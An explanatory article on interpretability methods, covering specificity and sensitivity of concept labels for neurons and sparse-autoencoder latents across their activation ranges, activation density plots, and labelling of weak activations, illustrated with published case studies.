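# Specificity and sensitivity of a unit's concept label across its activation range

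## What do specificity and sensitivity mean for a unit's label?

Much interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, consists of giving a network's parts short labels such as "Arabic script" or "terms from reinforcement learning". Specificity and sensitivity measure how well such a label fits. Specificity is the share of the part's firings on which the concept is present, and sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the part fires. A label can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a part labeled "Arabic script" that fires on one Arabic word in a thousand, and on nothing else, has perfect specificity but almost no sensitivity. If it fired on every word of every language instead, it would have perfect sensitivity, but its specificity would be no better than chance.

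### Units, activations and labels

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Some layers, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), compute weighted sums of these numbers and apply a fixed nonlinear function, the nonlinearity, to each sum. A neuron is one of the resulting values, and its activation is the value it takes on a particular token. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use "neuron" only in this sense because elsewhere in the network one could rotate the coordinates without changing what the network computes, so there is no particular reason for a single coordinate to mean anything. The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the coordinates there would generally change the computation.

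Neurons have a reputation for being hard to label. In a small one-layer language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. (A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.) They responded by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder or SAE, to rebuild the activations of the first from a larger set of learned units, only a few of which are active at a time:

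$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of neuron activations on one token, $d_i$ is a direction in the space of those activations, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of SAE latent $i$, which measures how much of that direction the token contains. $W_e$ and the $b$ terms are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activation of the latents. The second penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given token. In their main run, Bricken and colleagues reconstructed the activations of 512 neurons from 4,096 latents. Anthropic later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. In this report, "unit" means either a neuron or a latent.

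Researchers usually label a unit by looking at the inputs that excite it most. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran a large body of chats and web text through the model and kept the excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron. They then showed 10 to 20 of these excerpts to a second language model, with delimiters around the tokens that excited the neuron, and asked it for descriptions. A third model used each description to predict the neuron's activations on fresh excerpts, and the description that gave the best predictions became the label.

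Each neuron in that model got two labels. In many recent language models a neuron's activation is a product,

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is the input to the MLP, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two sides, or poles, can respond to different things. One neuron in Choi and colleagues' collection has excerpts about Portland and Puget Sound at its negative extreme and mentions of the "east coast" and the "Eastern" Sierra at its positive one. *GLUScope* (2026), which presents a tool for browsing such neurons, goes further and separates four cases, because a positive product can come from two positive factors or from two negative ones. For the definitions that follow, two poles are enough: a label for the negative pole works like any other label once the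 sign of $a$ is flipped.

### The definitions

Write $C$ for "the concept is present" and $t$ for the firing threshold, the activation above which the unit counts as firing. Then

$$\text{specificity}(t) = P(C \mid a > t), \qquad \text{sensitivity}(t) = P(a > t \mid C)$$

Both formulas relate the unit's firing to the concept's presence, but they condition on different events. To measure specificity, one collects cases where the unit fires and checks them for the concept. To measure sensitivity, one collects occurrences of the concept and checks whether the unit fires on them. This is usually more work because one has to find the occurrences without relying on the unit's activations.

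For an SAE latent with a ReLU, $t = 0$ is a natural choice because the latent is exactly zero on most tokens. The product neurons above are almost never exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a threshold for them, and both scores depend on that choice.

Specificity also has a version for a single slice of the activation range, an activation bin $B$:

$$\text{specificity}(B) = P(C \mid a \in B)$$

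Bricken and colleagues report both an overall figure and a figure for each activation bin for a latent that responds to Arabic script. They used a program as a proxy for human judgement, which estimates from a token's characters how likely it is to come from Arabic text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Across the bins, that second share ranges from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. The 81% is an average over the bins, weighted by the number of firings in each. An overall figure can therefore hide large differences between bins, so researchers draw activation density plots to see the bins separately.

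The vocabulary needs some care. Bricken and colleagues' "specificity" is what statisticians call precision, and "sensitivity" is recall. Gurnee and colleagues use the statisticians' names and compute both from counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

"Sensitivity" has the same meaning here as in medicine, but "specificity" has a different one. A medical test's specificity is its true-negative rate, the share of healthy people who test negative. For a unit, that would be the share of concept-free tokens that don't activate it.

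Some authors also swap precision and recall. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools for automatic labelling, treats the label as the classifier and the unit's firing as the truth. Its example is a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" covers every firing, but also many places where the latent doesn't fire, so EleutherAI says this label has high recall and low precision. With the label's concept as the truth, as in the formulas above, the same label has high specificity and low sensitivity.

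### Why the true-negative rate misleads

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000,000 tokens through a model, and 1,000 of them contain the concept in the label. The unit fires on 700 of those and on 6,300 others.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 700 | 6,300 | 7,000 |
| Unit silent | 300 | 992,700 | 993,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Specificity is 700 out of 7,000, or 10%. The true-negative rate, which is what medicine calls specificity, is 992,700 out of 999,000, or 99.4%. That figure might make the label look excellent, even though nine in ten of the unit's firings are on tokens that don't fit it. Accuracy is also misleading, because the unit agrees with the label on 99.3% of tokens, but a unit that never fired would agree on 99.9%.

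The cause is the base rate, the share of tokens that contain the concept, which here is 0.1%. Almost everything in the data is a negative, so even a tiny rate of false alarms produces more firings than the concept itself can. With $s$ for sensitivity, $f$ for the share of concept-free tokens on which the unit fires, and $b$ for the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

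The unit in the table has $s = 70\%$ and $f = 0.63\%$. If both stay fixed and the concept becomes ten times as common, specificity rises from 10% to 53%. On a test set in which half the tokens contain the concept, it reaches 99%. Specificity therefore depends on the body of text as well as on the unit and its label, and a figure from a balanced test set can greatly overstate specificity on text where the concept is rare.

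Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It scored above 0.95 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, when tested on separating title tokens from non-title tokens. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations by raw count. The rest were section titles, which are such a small part of all non-title text that they barely affected the summary statistics.

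One partial remedy is to report the base rate next to the specificity. A unit that fired at random would have a specificity equal to the base rate, so the ratio of the two gives the improvement over chance. This ratio is 100 for the invented unit and about 620 for the Arabic latent. The remedy is only partial because a label with a ratio of 100 can still be wrong nine times out of ten.

### What happens as the threshold rises

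The same 7,000 firings might spread over the activation range like this:

| Activation | Firings in bin | With the concept | Specificity in bin | Specificity from here up | Sensitivity from here up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 5,600 | 140 | 2.5% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 to 5 | 1,100 | 310 | 28% | 40% | 56% |
| 5 to 8 | 280 | 230 | 82% | 83% | 25% |
| above 8 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 2% |

Raising the activation threshold excludes some firings where the concept is absent, which raises specificity, and some where it is present, which lowers sensitivity. A researcher who counts only activations above 5 can report a specificity of 83%, but those activations cover only a quarter of the concept's occurrences.

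Raising the threshold can never increase sensitivity, because it only removes firings. It usually increases specificity, but can reduce it if the unit's strongest activations are responses to something other than the concept in the label. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to the phrase "social security" and may respond even more strongly to some unrelated phrases. Raising the threshold for those neurons could make the label "social security" less specific.

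The 20 strongest examples for the unit in the table all contain the concept in its label, and the label fits every firing in the top bin. These examples are good evidence that the label is specific at the peak, but they provide no evidence about the 5,600 weak firings at the bottom, of which 140 fit. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels may not describe activations well below the top, and that some of the behaviour researchers want to explain depends on those activations.

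The top examples contain no information about sensitivity, and adding more of them does not help. The 300 occurrences that the unit misses have no activation above zero, so they cannot appear in a list of firings of any length. Random text is also a poor way to find them, since only about one token in 3,300 is a miss. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a latent whose top inputs are all harmful requests. The list would look the same whether the latent fired on every harmful request, as one would hope, or only on a small and arbitrary subset.

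Because finding all occurrences of a concept is hard, some recent work replaces the condition "the concept is present" with one that is easier to produce. Tian and colleagues have a language model write new texts that resemble a latent's top examples, and define sensitivity as the share of these texts that activate the latent. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests whether a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. Both measures are reasonable, but neither is interchangeable with $P(a > t \mid C)$, because a latent could stay active on every paraphrase of the texts on which it fires and still miss most occurrences of its concept elsewhere.

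### Does "monosemantic" require both?

A unit that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and a unit that responds to several unrelated ones is polysemantic. Some definitions of monosemantic are stricter than others. In the appendix to their paper, Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if it "activates if and only if a certain feature is present", where a feature is a property of the input that most people would recognise. This definition requires 100% sensitivity, meaning that the neuron fires whenever the feature is present, and 100% specificity, meaning that it never fires when the feature is absent. In the main text, they describe a monosemantic neuron as one that activates for exactly one feature. A neuron that fired on a tenth of all French text and on nothing else would meet the main-text definition but not the one in the appendix, because its sensitivity to French would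 be only 10%.

Bricken and colleagues test for both specificity and sensitivity but put more weight on specificity, which they consider more important for ruling out polysemanticity. This seems right for that purpose, because a polysemantic unit fires on unrelated things, and missing an occurrence of a concept does not make a unit fire on anything unrelated. Their Arabic latent does not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another latent specific to Arabic fires instead. They do not count these misses against the latent's being monosemantic, though they would have to under the if-and-only-if definition.

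Either way, somebody must decide what counts as one concept. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things such as dice and poetry, from faceted neurons, which respond to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. They concede that the line between the two is subjective. Similarly, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that responses that look unrelated may turn out to have something in common once one understands the computation they serve.

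The threshold also matters here. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but adds that the share varies with how far into the weak activations one counts. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The label "Titanic" fits this neuron if the threshold is high, but if it is low, the label either has poor specificity or needs to be broader.

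A low score may reflect a poorly chosen label rather than a problem with the unit. Low specificity with high sensitivity can mean that the unit is polysemantic, or only that its concept is broader than the label. High specificity with low sensitivity suggests that its concept is narrower than the label. Gurnee and colleagues give an example of each from Pythia 6.9B, an open language model. One neuron fires on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles that modify nouns. Another fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives or several other verb forms. The first scores badly on specificity for the label "passive verb", and the second scores badly on sensitivity for "verb", but each follows a pattern that a longer label could describe.

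## How can we see what a unit responds to across its whole activation range?

To see a unit's whole range, researchers draw an activation density plot, a histogram of the unit's activations in which colour marks the inputs that contain the concept. Weak activations are on the left and strong ones on the right. If the label is good, the concept's colour fills the right-hand bars, and the plot shows how far the colour extends to the left. Studies established the method between 2020 and 2024, first on image models and then on language models.

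### Drawing the plot

The first step is to run a large, varied sample of inputs through the network and record the unit's activation on each. The sample has to be large because strong activations are rare. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) plotted neurons from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and had to check millions of images to fill the bins for the most extreme activations.

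The next step is to decide whether each input contains the concept. This is trivial when the concept is a single token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) plots a latent that fires on apostrophes by counting how often each token occurs in each part of the activation range. Most of the tokens are apostrophes, particularly at higher activations. The same method works for latents that fire on full stops, newlines or the word "the", but when a latent fires on many different tokens, a program, a person or a language model has to judge whether each input contains the concept.

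A program can label every input in the sample, but a person can label only a few hundred. A few hundred firings picked at random would nearly all be weak, so researchers who label by hand usually draw the same number of inputs from each activation bin. They also hide the activations from the labeller, who might otherwise be more inclined to see the concept in an image known to excite the neuron. They then plot the share of each category in each bin. Every bar in this version of the plot has the same height, and the concept's share of a bar is the specificity in that bin, $P(C \mid a \in B)$.

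Equal samples from each bin need reweighting before anyone quotes an overall figure, because each bin should count in proportion to its number of firings:

$$P(C \mid a > t) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid a \in B)\; P(a \in B \mid a > t)$$

If a researcher labelled 20 inputs from each of the four activation bins of the invented unit described earlier, they would expect to find the concept in about 53% of the 80 inputs, but the unit's specificity is only 10%.

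Neither version of the plot reveals much about a unit's sensitivity, because the inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the unit are lost among the far more numerous inputs that don't activate it and lack the concept. Goh and colleagues say their own plots show a neuron's precision but not its recall.

### What counts as a low activation

There are at least three ways to cut up an activation range, and "low" means something different in each. Equal-width bins divide the range from zero to the highest observed activation into equal steps. Quantiles of the firings put the same number of firings into each bin. Quantiles of all inputs put the same number of inputs into each bin, including those on which the unit is silent. Here is what each method does to the invented unit in its sample of a million tokens, if its highest activation is 10:

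| Bins | Bottom fifth | Top fifth | Share of top fifth with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal widths | 5,600 firings between 0 and 2 | 20 firings above 8 | 100% |
| Quantiles of the firings | The 1,400 weakest firings, all below 2 | 1,400 firings above 2 | 40% |
| Quantiles of all inputs | 200,000 silent tokens | All 7,000 firings and 193,000 silent tokens | 0.4% |

"The label fits the top fifth of the range" means little unless the reader knows how the researcher made the bins. Bins based on quantiles of all inputs are of little use for an SAE latent, because it is exactly zero on most tokens, but they can work for neurons that are almost never exactly zero.

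Equal-width bins are the most common choice in the early studies. They divide the range as finely for rare strong activations as for common weak ones, so the number of activations per bin can be extremely uneven. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to curves at a particular orientation. Above zero, its activations follow an exponential distribution. If a unit with such a distribution fires 100,000 times and a researcher divides its range into 11 equal bins, the weakest bin will hold about 65% of the firings and the strongest about three firings. The bin boundaries also depend on the sample, because a larger sample tends to contain a higher maximum, which widens every bin.

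Equal-width bins are still a sensible way to choose examples for labelling, because they guarantee that someone looks at every level of activation. But a reader who wants to know what a typical firing looks like also needs the number of firings in each bin.

### Weighting firings by their strength

How well the curve neuron's label seems to fit can change a lot once we account for the number of firings. Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, drawing a fixed number from each bin of 100 activation units. Each image went into one of four categories: a curve near the neuron's preferred orientation that crosses most of the image; an imperfect curve, such as one that is too flat or slightly rotated; a curve more than 45 degrees off; and no curve. The categories separated cleanly by activation, and images with strong activations reliably showed curves.

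Cammarata and colleagues also looked at the negative values that enter the ReLU. The ReLU sets these to zero, but they still show how close the neuron came to firing. Images with values near zero tended to have straight lines or no arcs, and those with the most negative values had curves at the wrong orientation. This supports the label, because the value tracks resemblance to one kind of curve across the whole range, not only at the peak.

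However, the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When Cammarata and colleagues rescaled the plot so that each bin's height matched its frequency in the data, the strong activations became too small to see. Most of the images labelled as curves now appeared to be ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. They attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. There are so many weak and silent cases that a small error rate among them can produce more images labelled as curves than all the strong activations do. They chose not to give a precision-recall curve because labelling errors could dominate the recall figure.

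They proposed a different weighting, the contribution to expected value. If $p(a)$ is the frequency of activation $a$, the height of the plot at $a$ is

$$a \cdot p(a)$$

A firing at 8 therefore counts as much as eight firings at 1, and inputs that don't activate the unit count for nothing. The area of each colour is the share of the unit's total activation that comes from that category. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activation. For the invented unit, the concept accounts for 10% of the firings but 25% of the total activation, if we take the middle of each bin as its typical activation (and 9 for the top bin). The weakest bin still supplies about half of the total, so the weighting reduces the influence of weak firings but doesn't remove it.

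The expected value plot weights each activation in proportion to its strength. Cammarata and colleagues offer this as a reasonable estimate of how much an activation matters, and note that strong activations may matter even more than this weighting implies. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the highest of several neighbouring values.

They attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. To check, they multiplied the previous layer's activations by the curve neuron's weights and generated pictures of what had excited the neuron in each image. Many of the images Cammarata had not labelled as curves turned out to contain subtle ones. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, which made faint curves hard to judge. The check is useful but not fully independent of the label, because the pictures depend on the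 weights of a neuron that prefers curves, so one would expect them to look somewhat curved.

### A worked example: Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues applied these methods to SAE latents in a language model. Their best-known case is the latent that responds to Arabic script, for which they could replace the human labeller with a program. It gives a string of text $s$ a score for how much more probable the string is under Arabic script than in the data as a whole:

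$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The right-hand side is easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Bricken and colleagues set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character comes from those blocks and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. With $P(\text{Arabic})$ at 0.13%, the score is about +6.6 in the first case and −16 in the second, so it is close to a yes-or-no answer.

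The model often splits an Arabic character into two tokens. For each of these partial tokens, the researchers sampled random occurrences and counted how many were in Arabic text. A latent can also respond to earlier tokens, so they scored several stretches of text ending at the current token and kept the highest score.

The specificity figures given earlier come from this density plot. The lowest, 25% where the latent is barely active, is still about 190 times the share of Arabic in the data, so even the weakest firings are evidence that the text is Arabic. In the expected value plot, most of the latent's total activation comes from Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model from a different random starting point and found a very similar Arabic latent that was more specific than the first at activations between 0 and 1.

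For sensitivity they turned to correlation. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy, which they thresholded at zero. They describe this as a joint measure of sensitivity and specificity that also takes the size of activations into account. To see why it is a joint measure, suppose that the unit and the proxy can each only be on or off, and that both are rarely on. Then

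$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

If this held exactly for the Arabic latent, a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This is only a rough estimate because the latent's activation is graded. The formula also shows that a middling correlation doesn't help us decide whether a label is too narrow or too broad for the unit. The invented unit, with a specificity of 10% and a sensitivity of 70%, has a correlation of about 0.26, and so would a unit with those two figures swapped.

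Other latents tend to fire on the tokens that the main latent actually misses, as with the prefix "al-". When a character spans two tokens, for example, the main latent fires only on the last one, and another latent fires on the first. Because the SAE has divided the concept among several latents, the sensitivity of any one latent understates how well the SAE as a whole represents Arabic.

Density plots are just as useful for showing that a unit does not deserve a label. Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the Arabic latent's. Its plot is mostly other non-English languages, with a small sliver of Arabic. The sliver is evidence that this neuron responds to Arabic, among many other things. They also searched the 20 strongest examples of every neuron and found Arabic in only one example of one neuron, so someone who relied on top examples would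 conclude that the model's neurons carry almost no information about Arabic.

### When the proxy is wrong

An activation density plot is accurate only if the judgements used to colour it are accurate. Another latent studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to DNA sequences, which appear in text as long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Their proxy counted only random strings of those four letters that were at least two tokens long, because a single token such as "CAT" often has nothing to do with DNA. All ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA sequences. At lower activations, a substantial share of the firings did not meet the proxy's criteria, so the latent seemed to respond to other things as well.

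To find out what those firings were, they drew random examples at four levels of activation, including zero, and compared cases where the proxy did and didn't fire. In all but two of the disagreements, the latent's activity did indicate a DNA sequence. The proxy had rejected sequences with a space, such as "TGG AGT", and others with punctuation or missing letters. In one case, the proxy fired on a genuine sequence and the latent did not, but the latent started firing on the next token.

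One of Bricken and colleagues' corrections is more debatable. The latent also fires on the "5'-" in "5'-TCT", which is not DNA but should be followed by DNA, and the model predicts the following text worse without the latent. They count this firing as correct. That is reasonable if the label is "DNA is here or about to begin", but that label is slightly different from "DNA sequence". Anyone who checks a proxy's errors by hand has to make decisions like this, and can easily make them in the label's favour.

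They reported a correlation with the proxy for four latents, and the disagreements have a different source in each case:

| Latent | Correlation with proxy | Known sources of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy rejects sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other latents fire on "al-" and on the first part of split characters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another latent fires on the first part of split characters; the proxy rejects shared punctuation and spaces |
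| Base64 (a way of writing data as text) | 0.38 | The proxy accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a latent of their own |

A proxy that is too narrow, like the one for DNA, lowers the measured specificity because it counts correct firings as errors. The base64 proxy is too broad, so it adds false occurrences of the concept and lowers the measured sensitivity. Weak activations don't account for every error. Some of the Hebrew latent's strong firings also fail the test, apparently because they are on spaces and punctuation marks, which are outside the Hebrew blocks of Unicode.

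### Concepts that no simple rule can detect

Bricken and colleagues chose these four latents because proxies for them were easy to write. They say this would be difficult for most latents, such as one that responds to text about fantasy games. For a broader sample, one of the team, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons blind, using examples from 11 equal-width intervals between zero and the unit's maximum activation. They sampled the whole range because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at their highest activations. The work involved limited the sample to 412 intervals from 162 units.

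Jermyn first formed an interpretation of the unit from examples across all the intervals and from the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next. The interpretation could then earn up to 14 points:

- up to 3 for confidence in it;
- up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it;
- up to 3 for how well the unit's effects on the next token fit it, with 1 point available if the effects that didn't fit were clearly weaker than those that did;
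- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation itself was.

The marks add up to 15, but a unit with perfect marks for its effects can't get the extra point. The median interval from a latent scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. Intervals with stronger activations also fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones.

The details of the scoring can't explain a difference as large as 12 versus 0, but the score does not measure specificity. Only 5 of the 14 points depend on whether the activating tokens fit the interpretation, and "specific" in the last item refers to how narrow the interpretation is, not how often the concept is present when the unit fires. One person made all the ratings, which cover an average of only two or three intervals per unit. They are good evidence that latents in this model are easier to interpret than neurons,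 and that interpretations fit less well at weak activations, but they can't give a reliable curve for any individual unit.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, obtained many more judgements per unit by giving the job to a language model. They had trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and many of these latents respond to concepts too abstract for a proxy. For each of four latents, they took roughly 1,000 firings and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well the label matched the text. Templeton and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3:

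| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the text on which the latent fires |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to that text, or related to something near it |
| 1 | The label is related to the context only vaguely, or only to a more distant part of it |
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole context |

They then plotted how common each score was at each nonzero level of activation. Strong activations matched the labels closely for all four latents, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. The scores fell as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. The transit latent activates weakly on assembly instructions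 about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

A graded scale can separate near misses from unrelated text. A yes-or-no proxy for the Golden Gate Bridge would count a firing on another San Francisco landmark and a firing on a cake recipe as equally wrong. However, graded scores don't translate directly into specificity. To get a percentage, one has to decide whether a 2 counts as the concept being present, and that choice can change the result a lot in the middle of the range. Templeton and colleagues checked a number of Opus's grades by hand and found them generally correct, but they had picked the four latents because their interpretations were straightforward. They also graded random latents and random neurons from the preceding layer, and the latents were significantly more specific.

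A published critique, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, considers the weaker activations in the same plot. It accepts that the Golden Gate Bridge latent corresponds to the bridge at very high activations, but points out that the median text on which the latent is active scores 0, meaning that the bridge is irrelevant to it. This is compatible with what Templeton and colleagues report, because they describe the latent by level of activation, while the critique describes it by number of firings. On an axis of activation strength, the weaker half of a unit's firings can occupy a thin strip at the left, so readers can easily miss that most of the firings are there.

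### From one label to several categories

All of these methods start from a label and measure how well it fits. Goh and colleagues instead sorted the inputs into several categories, so their plots also show what else a unit responds to. They divided each neuron's range into equal-width bins, from its most negative activation to its most positive, and sampled the same number of images from each. A labeller looked through the images without seeing the activations, chose categories that seemed salient, and assigned each image to one. According to the paper's list of contributions, Cammarata did this for three CLIP neurons, labelling more than 1,500 images in total. The labeller already had a hypothesis about the neuron, so the choice of categories was not neutral. The plots also can't distinguish between two kinds of image in the same category, because both get the same colour.

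One of the three neurons responds to Donald Trump. Cammarata labelled about 650 images for it, and more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Values this high occur because activations have much thicker tails than a normal distribution. At lower activations the neuron also responds to people who worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Images related to black and gay rights had strongly negative activations, but the sample contained only four of them. Goh and colleagues therefore took 20 more from an image search, without looking at their activations first, and found that these reliably fell between roughly −3 and −6 standard deviations. A bin with a few dozen images may contain only one or two from a rare category, and a follow-up like this is a quick way to check whether they are representative.

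They also drew a plot in the opposite direction, from concept to activation. They searched for photographs of various public figures giving a speech at a microphone, removed those without a clear view of the face, and recorded the median activation for each person. Because this plot starts from occurrences of the concept, it can help show how sensitive the unit is, which the other plots don't. However, the images a search engine returns may not be typical of those the model encounters.

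Another neuron responds most strongly to content about mental illness, such as the words "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy". In the low to middle part of its range it responds to common negative emotions such as sadness, and its most negative activations are for topics such as exercise, sports and music events. The label fits less closely as activations weaken, but the categories remain clearly related.

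The third neuron, which responds to East Africa, activates most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium strength, the images are mostly of people, and the neuron seems to respond mainly to their ethnicity. Goh and colleagues called it the first neuron they had studied closely that had a distinct change of regime between medium and strong activations. Medium activations are also much more common than strong ones, so a label based on the top examples, such as "East African flags and country names", would not describe most of the images that activate the neuron.

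## Can a unit respond to one concept at its peak and others lower down?

Some units do. For example, one CLIP neuron responds to East African flags at high activations and to people at medium ones. Finding such units requires labeling weak activations as well as strong ones, which most methods don't do. Since 2023, several groups have labeled more of the activation range, first in image models and then in language models.

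A label can fail to fit a unit's weak activations in at least three ways. The invented unit described earlier fires 5,460 times below an activation of 2 on tokens that lack its concept. Suppose that the concept is violins:

| Pattern | What the 5,460 firings might be on | What would improve the label |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated second concept | Mostly sailing | A second label for the weak activations |
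| A looser version of the same concept | Mostly cellos, orchestras and concert halls | A broader label |
| No discernible concept | Recipes, tax law, football scores and so on, about as often as in any text | Nothing, except limiting the label to strong activations |

An activation density plot with one colour for violins would look the same in all three cases. A unit can also show different patterns at different levels of activation.

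### Two ways to label the whole range

The most direct approach is to cut the range into slices and label each one. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) did this for image classifiers, where a unit has an activation at every location in the image. It built on Network Dissection, an older method that takes the top 0.5% of a unit's activations and finds the concept whose labeled image regions overlap most with them. Other researchers had since replaced the single concept with a logical formula that joins several concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT.

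La Rosa and colleagues sort all of a unit's nonzero activations into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar values together. Because activations are single numbers, the groups are five consecutive slices of the range. For each slice, a search looks for the formula of three concepts with the highest intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap S|}{|M \cup S|}$$

$M$ is the set of image locations where the activation falls in the slice, and $S$ is the set of locations that fit the formula according to the dataset's annotations. IoU combines specificity and sensitivity, both computed for the slice:

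$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{specificity}} + \frac{1}{\text{sensitivity}} - 1$$

It can therefore be high only if both are high.

Five formulas of three concepts give up to 15 concepts per unit. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, object that this is hard to understand because the concepts interact in complicated ways. They describe a neuron with a single weighted sum instead:

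$$a(x) \approx \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

$P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$, taken either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method fits the weights to all the training images, not just those that activate the neuron most, so a concept that activates the neuron only weakly can still enter the sum with a small weight. A regression first finds promising concepts. A search then adds them one at a time until there are ten or another would barely improve the predictions.

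For one neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50, the predicted activation is a sum that begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. The snowmobile term adds 2.78 if the image certainly contains a snowmobile and 1.39 if it is 50% likely to contain one.

To test the sums, Oikarinen and Weng used a different version of SigLIP to predict activations on 10,000 images not used in the fitting. For neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations. The best of three methods that describe only the strongest activations reached 0.19. The improvement is large, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variance. The rest could come from concepts missing from the sum, SigLIP's mistakes, or activity that follows no concept.

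### Unrelated concepts

Neuron 136, the snowmobile neuron, is Oikarinen and Weng's main example of a unit that responds to more than one concept. Its density plot divides activations into eight equal-width bins. Snow and skiing dominate at the highest activations, while dogs and similar animals are common at lower ones. The methods that describe only the strongest activations identified the snow concept but not the animals.

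Snow and dogs are less clearly unrelated. ImageNet, the photo collection used to train this network, has a category for dog sleds and includes several dog breeds that people associate with snow. One would have to check whether the neuron also responds to other breeds on grass or a sofa. If it does, the dogs are probably a second concept. If it doesn't, they may be a looser version of the first.

In La Rosa and colleagues' example, the labels for a unit's slices involve a windmill, a closet and an amusement park, which are harder to connect. They inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the range, while the rest responded to related concepts at every level. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas had earlier put the share of units with unrelated concepts at 31%, using only the highest activations.

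It would be easy to conclude from these two figures that weak activations are much more mixed than strong ones. However, a unit with five formulas has more opportunities to fail than a unit with one. If each slice independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, the share of units with at least one such slice would be

$$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 84\%$$

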